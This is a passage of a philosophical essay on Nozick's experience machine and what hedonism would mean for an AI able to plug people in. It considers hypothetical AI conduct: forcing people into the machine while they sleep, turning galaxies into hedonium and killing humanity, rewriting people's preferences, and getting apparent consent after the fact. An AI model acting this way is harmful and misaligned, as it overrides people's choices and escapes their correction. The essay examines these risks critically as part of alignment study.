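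A defender of Nozick could stop appealing to people's reactions altogether. Geist considers the view that a verdict on a thought experiment depends on the arguments philosophers give for it, which would make surveys of intuitions irrelevant. But Geist thinks Nozick's arguments are too weak to support his verdict. A hedonist can say, for example, that we want to actually do things because people who pursue pleasure directly seldom get much of it. Like Hewitt's similar explanation, this accounts for the desire but doesn't show that doing things has no value of its own.

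### Removing evidence and reversing it

Even if fear, duty and confusion explained every refusal, it would not follow that life in the machine is as good as life outside. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is stuck at 30 degrees gives us reason to disregard its reading, but doesn't show that the room is cold.

In the earlier odds calculation, widespread refusal tripled the odds that reality matters. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, triples them, and then learns that people would have refused just as often if hedonism were true. The refusals then favour neither view, so she returns to even odds. To favour hedonism on this evidence, she would need a reason to think people are more likely to refuse if hedonism is true, and none of the explanations above provides one.

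Weijers and Geist both respect this limit. Weijers does not treat the answers about Boris as strong evidence for hedonism. Geist argues that the experience machine does not refute utilitarianism, but concedes that it gives a weak reason to reject utilitarian theories that are based on experience alone, because someone might yet explain the conflicting answers in a way that saves Nozick's argument.

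Hedonists also rely on intuitions for some of their evidence. Bramble traces much of hedonism's appeal to the feeling that something with no effect on a person's experiences does not "touch" her in the way a benefit or harm must. This feeling does not do well on the three tests either.

The refusal seems to change with the wording of the question. Weijers says that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience can affect how well their lives go, but that their answers often contradict what they would say about someone insulting them behind their backs. This is his impression and not a survey result, but the inconsistency is like the one hedonists find in refusals of the machine.

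We can also explain the feeling without assuming it is true. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated injury tended to outlive animals that did not, so evolution would have made us care about pleasure and pain whether or not they were all that mattered. Bramble notes that hedonism has few advocates among contemporary philosophers. He asks those who dismiss anti-hedonistic intuitions which intuitions about well-being they would keep. Silverstein seems to make an exception for the desire for happiness, but Bramble finds the argument for this exception underdeveloped.

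A hedonist can answer that we know the goodness of pleasure from experience. A woman with a migraine does not need a thought experiment to learn that it is bad for her, because its badness seems to be part of what she feels. An evolutionary story about pain would not persuade her that the migraine was not bad for her. In the same way, the hedonist says, anyone enjoying a pleasure is directly aware that it is good. Contact with reality is different, because P and Q feel exactly the same, so if P's life is better, she cannot tell from her experience.

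This is a good reason to be more confident that pleasure is good than that contact with reality is. But hedonism says that only pleasure is good for people, and experience could not show that, because something outside experience would go unfelt whether or not it was good for them.

The hedonist might add that we should not believe in further goods without evidence for them. That would be reasonable if she had discredited all the evidence, but the explanations above cast doubt on only part of it. They are more effective against people's refusal to plug in than against the judgement that Q, who was never offered a choice, is worse off than P.

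## What follows for an AI that could plug people in

According to premise 3, designers should not give an AI an objective that favours what is worse for people. Hedonistic utilitarians dispute this, even though it sounds obvious. They count everyone's pleasure, so they would accept an outcome that was worse for existing people if other minds gained enough.

Even if life in the machine would be better for people, it doesn't follow that an AI may impose it on them. A surgeon can correctly believe that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it after she refuses.

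### The case for accepting the outcome

The philosopher David Pearce wants to phase out the biology of involuntary suffering. In posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he writes that classical utilitarianism, applied on a cosmic scale, seems to lead inescapably to a system that converts us into "utilitronium", roughly what Bostrom calls hedonium. He adds that someone who expected a sudden intelligence explosion, and did not want to be converted, might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as a severe existential risk. Pearce himself tentatively predicts that our descendants will edit their own biology and live on gradients of bliss, though he finds a spreading wave of utilitronium plausible in the end.

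A hedonist can make a better case for the experience machine than for hedonium, because the people in the machine survive. If hedonism is true, those who refuse are mistaken about their own good and lose years of happiness by refusing. Pearce points out that hundreds of millions of people find their days tedious, and that greater intelligence would not appeal to them unless they also felt better. A designer who finds the machine distasteful may feel that way only because their own life is comfortable. We also impose benefits on people who have not agreed to them, as when parents vaccinate a toddler or doctors treat an unconscious man.

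This is a serious argument for offering the machine to people who are suffering, whom Nozick set aside, but a much weaker one for imposing it. Most adults, unlike the toddler and the unconscious man, can decide for themselves. Pearce's own account of rationality also counts against imposing the machine. He argues that an ideal rational agent gives other people's preferences their full weight even though she cannot feel them herself. In his example, a slave owner frees her slaves because their wish for freedom is stronger than her wish for comfort. By that standard, a strong wish to stay out of the machine also counts.

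### If hedonistic utilitarianism is true

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses telling an AI to work out what is objectively right and then do it. He worries that the answer might be hedonistic utilitarianism. The AI might then convert every galaxy it could reach into hedonium, and we would probably all die.

Bostrom suggests sparing the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years, and using a hundred billion other galaxies to produce pleasure. The pleasure lost would be a tiny fraction of the total. He admits that anyone who prefers this plan, as he is inclined to, does not put acting rightly above everything else, but he thinks such a person can still give morality great weight.

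Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that creating hedonium elsewhere can justify sparing the Milky Way, as Bostrom's plan does. The choice between that plan and total conversion affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant, just as a murderer cannot excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. If sparing the galaxy meant 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones, Häggström thinks sparing it would be far worse than any other immoral act in history. Yet he shares Bostrom's preference for sparing it and says he doesn't know what he would do.

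Häggström is right about how large the loss would be if the theory were true. But how much weight people give morality depends on everything they would sacrifice for it. A woman who gives away everything except her house cares a good deal about others, even though selling the house would save more lives. Bostrom would likewise sacrifice nearly everything, though he still has to admit that keeping the rest is wrong by the theory's standard.

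Pearce suggests a similar compromise, in which hedonium surrounds the region where sentient beings live. He thinks most utilitarians who care about preferences, or only about preventing suffering, would be indifferent to the hedonium outside. He also wonders whether the idea is too optimistic.

A hedonist about well-being need not favour total conversion. Even if only pleasure is good for people, conversion is bad for those it kills, because they lose all the pleasure they would have had. To favour conversion, a hedonist must also believe that the pleasure of new minds can make up for the deaths it causes.

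Designers may not get to choose an AI's values. In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) considers what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. If it held and hedonistic utilitarianism were true, a superintelligent AI would produce hedonium whatever goal its designers had given it. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order. If it fails, designers might be able to choose the AI's values, and would then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

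Even a committed hedonistic utilitarian has a reason to hesitate before giving an AI that goal. In his 2014 post, Häggström imagines that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure, and that evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The best possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, which an AI could reach by exterminating everything that feels. An AI that mistakenly believed suffering outweighed pleasure in every life would also exterminate everything that feels.

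### Why consent matters

An AI could wrong people by putting them in the machine even if nobody died and everyone inside were happier. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer or doctor, where the client relies on the professional's superior knowledge but keeps the final choice.

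A hedonist can value consent as a means to happiness, because people hate being forced and worry that they might be next. But an AI could avoid causing either kind of distress. It could plug in a sleeping woman, as in Bramble's version of the thought experiment, and she would never find out. If it plugged in everyone on the same night, nobody would be left to worry. The woman's earlier refusal would then make no difference to how a hedonistic objective scored the outcome.

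Designers need a rule that people may make their own decisions about their lives, even bad ones, if a person's refusal to plug in is to count in its own right. A hedonist about well-being can accept this rule because it concerns what others may do to people, not what is good for them.

Consent to the machine is also hard to withdraw, because a user who has forgotten entering it does not know there is anything to leave. The exits in Nozick's first version would let her reconsider, but they are unpleasant, so a system that counted only pleasure would have a reason to remove them.

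### What to do when unsure about hedonism

Suppose an AI has to advise a woman who would accept its recommendation. Neither the AI nor its designers know whether hedonism is true, so they give it a probability h. Let g be the extra pleasure she would get in the machine, and r what she would lose by giving up contact with reality, if such contact matters. The expected benefit of entering is

h × g + (1 − h) × (g − r) = g − (1 − h) × r

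so entering has the higher expected value when

g > (1 − h) × r

If h is 0.3 and g is 4, this holds until r reaches about 5.7. So even if the designers thought hedonism was probably false, and that losing contact with reality would make her 5 points worse off if it mattered, the calculation would favour the machine.

| Probability of hedonism (h) | Entering is better until r reaches (with g = 4) |
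|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 40 |

Doubt about whether reality matters does not by itself rule the machine out. It makes a convinced hedonist more cautious about entering, but it also makes someone less opposed if she had been certain that reality matters, because she must now allow that she might lose nothing by going in.

The calculation assumes that a point of value means the same thing under both theories. One reason to accept this is that pleasure counts under both and can serve as the common unit. But someone could instead require the best possible life to get the same score under each theory. Suppose hedonism gives the best life 10 points, all for pleasure, while the rival theory gives it 10 for pleasure and 10 more for contact with reality. To bring both maximums to 10, we halve every value under the rival theory. With h at 0.3 and g at 4, entering is then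 better until r reaches about 7.4. For a woman whose r is 6.5, staying out is better on the first scale and entering is better on the second, even though the probability of hedonism and the facts about her life are the same in both cases.

The method becomes more troubling as the stakes grow. Take Häggström's 10^45 happy minds, count each as one unit, and give hedonistic utilitarianism a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The expected value of making them is 10^39, which far exceeds the 10^24 beings in the Milky Way, even if every other theory gives the new minds no value. A theory that involves large enough numbers will determine the choice almost no matter how unlikely it is. That is a good reason not to let a powerful AI act on such calculations without limits.

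### A choice nobody can take back

Because Nozick's machine is for life, finding out first whether hedonism is true can be better than entering now, even when entering has a higher expected value than staying out. Suppose h is 0.3, g is 4 and r is 5, so that entering now has an expected benefit of 0.5. If the woman could first find out whether hedonism is true, she would have a 30 percent chance of learning that it is, in which case she would enter and gain 4. Otherwise she would stay out and lose nothing. Her expected benefit would then be 1.2.

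She gives up pleasure while she waits. With these numbers, if she is certain to get an answer, waiting is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about 58 percent of her remaining life. If she has only a one in ten chance of getting an answer, and would enter the machine anyway without one, that limit falls to about 12 percent. Philosophers have argued about hedonism for a very long time, so the smaller figure may be more realistic. She would have much less reason to wait if she could leave the machine and keep thinking about the question while inside it.

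The risk is greater when an AI decides for everyone. If one person enters the machine by mistake, others can still notice and warn people, but if the whole population enters, everyone believes things are going well and nobody is left outside to discover the error. The AI might keep investigating, but if it scores outcomes only by pleasure, no discovery about the value of reality would give it a reason to let people out.

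### Whether serving preferences is safer

Since most people refuse the machine, an obvious alternative to a hedonistic objective is to have the AI give people what they want. This fits the desire theory of well-being, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call perhaps the most popular. It never implies that something benefits a person who doesn't care about it, whereas some objective list theories seem to.

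But on a simple desire theory, the minority who want to enter the machine would be better off inside, so an AI built on that theory would plug them in. Anyone who agrees with Nozick that contact with reality matters will count this against the theory. The objection to the AI's conduct is weaker, because these people would at least have chosen the machine.

An AI whose list of goods includes contact with reality could make the opposite mistake. If it kept a dying man who was in pain from entering the machine against his wishes, it would also be imposing a view of the good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the problem that someone must decide what goes on such a list, and whether it is permissible to disregard people who want something else.

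It also matters which wants the system counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report the philosopher Chris Heathwood's view that genuine attraction to something contributes to well-being, while a disposition to pursue it does not. A system that learned preferences from behaviour could easily confuse the two. For example, if a man cannot stop playing a video game he no longer likes, the system might infer that he longs to live in one.

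A more serious difficulty is that a powerful AI could change what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why a system that maximized the satisfaction of desires might do this. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all, and different people's preferences conflict. Rewriting the preferences would solve both problems. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Chalmers's warning against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

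### When the AI asks

An AI might not even need to rewire people to get more of them to choose the machine. If real people behaved like Weijers's and De Brigard's students, their answers would depend partly on when the AI asked. If it asked 100 people before plugging them in, 16 would agree. If it plugged in all 100 and asked afterwards, without describing their real lives, 46 would choose to stay.

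This is an inference from two separate surveys, neither of which tested it, and imagining that one has always lived in a machine is different from having done so. But it suggests how a system could get people's apparent consent for what it had already done to them.

People might even defend the result sincerely. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

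Kolber worried that people outside the machine may judge no better than people inside it. But if someone refuses to enter and an AI puts her in anyway, the AI had no part in her refusal, while it did give her the life she is now reluctant to lose. Her wish to stay therefore cannot justify its having put her there.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds only limited work on what an AI should optimize when people's preferences change. The obvious rules all have problems when applied to the experience machine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that a system serving a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. It also considers adding up her preferences over her lifetime, which requires weighting her past, present and future selves. This might not settle whether she should enter the machine, because either choice could create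 a majority of selves who approve of it. If she enters, her later selves may prefer to stay, and if she doesn't, they may be glad she stayed out.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Designers would compare how her preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline, which in some contexts might be minimal intervention. Suppose she would have a 10 percent chance of choosing the machine under the baseline, but a 60 percent chance after a year with the system. That 50-point difference would far exceed a limit of 5 percentage points a year.

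Such a limit would restrain a system that slowly talked people into entering. It would do less for the woman whom the AI plugs in while she sleeps. Her preferences need not change, since she still wants to live in the real world and wrongly believes that she does. To protect her, the AI also has to care whether her preferences are satisfied, not only whether she thinks they are.

### What people would want if they knew more

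Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories, which they explain by starting from desires about desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. An AI might therefore serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had formed their desires in ways they approve of.

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). Roughly, an AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. Muehlhauser and Helm think this general approach would leave room for moral progress and might remove some of the contradictions in people's present values. It would also have an advantage in the reversed scenarios, since a person's ideal preferences should not depend on whether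 she starts inside the machine.

But the approach depends on whether people would still refuse the machine after reflection, which the previous arguments left open. Silverstein's account implies that someone who understood why she wants contact with reality might stop treating the desire as evidence of value. An opponent of hedonism expects her to keep it, as most philosophers seem to. An AI could not settle this just by calculating more carefully, because the result depends on what its designers count as better conditions for reflection. For example, they would have to decide whether the idealized woman should try the machine first. She lacks information about how good it feels unless she tries it, but trying it may make her attached to it, which brings back the problem of the reversed scenarios.

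Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge similar gaps, asking which method of extrapolation an AI should use, whose values it should start from, and how far different people's values would converge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related distinction. Informed preferences can correct for false beliefs, such as the belief that the machine often breaks down, but they leave open how to help someone whose values really change.

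An ideal preference isn't consent. Even if an AI correctly predicted that a woman would choose the machine after ten years of thought, she would not have chosen it yet. The prediction would give the AI a reason to tell her about the machine and let her think.

### What recent alignment proposals do

Recent proposals mostly avoid choosing one theory of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They sort theories of well-being into four families, based on pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods, and the exercise of virtues and other human capacities. They don't pick one, and expect the four to support each other. For example, virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness.

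That is often true in ordinary life, where a tutoring system that helps a student understand physics may satisfy all four. The experience machine separates them by supplying the happiness without the friends or the achievements. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that designing an AI involves an unavoidable normative choice when values fundamentally conflict. They also leave open when a system may, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants.

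Some of the measurements they suggest would miss the difference too. They propose using changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of future well-being. A well-programmed machine would raise all three, since its user would feel free, capable and loved. They also suggest checking whether a system helps people build skills they can later use without it, which works better. Someone in the tank would fail that test, but only an outside observer could tell.

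One answer to disagreement is to let people and communities choose the goals a system pursues, and to have the system disclose its uncertainty and explain trade-offs. This approach doesn't assume, as Yudkowsky does, that human values would converge on one coherent set if extrapolated. It would at least prevent a single designer from imposing hedonism on everybody.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar approach to well-being. It says Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own notion of what is good for them. Anthropic describes its central ethical aim in terms of character. It wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. These are statements of intent and don't show how its models would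 act if they could plug people in.

The constitution also accepts forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is a small-scale ideal preference test. The test works well for the constitution's own example, a programmer who wants finished code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. It can't settle the case of the experience machine, because what people would endorse on reflection is what is in dispute there.

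The constitution's more specific guidance counts against secretly putting a sleeping person in a tank, because it treats manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty and encouraging genuine connection as signs of care. It is less useful for deciding what to do when a lonely man who understands what the machine is asks to enter it for life. Respect for his right to run his own life favours helping him enter, while concern for genuine connection favours trying to find him some company first.
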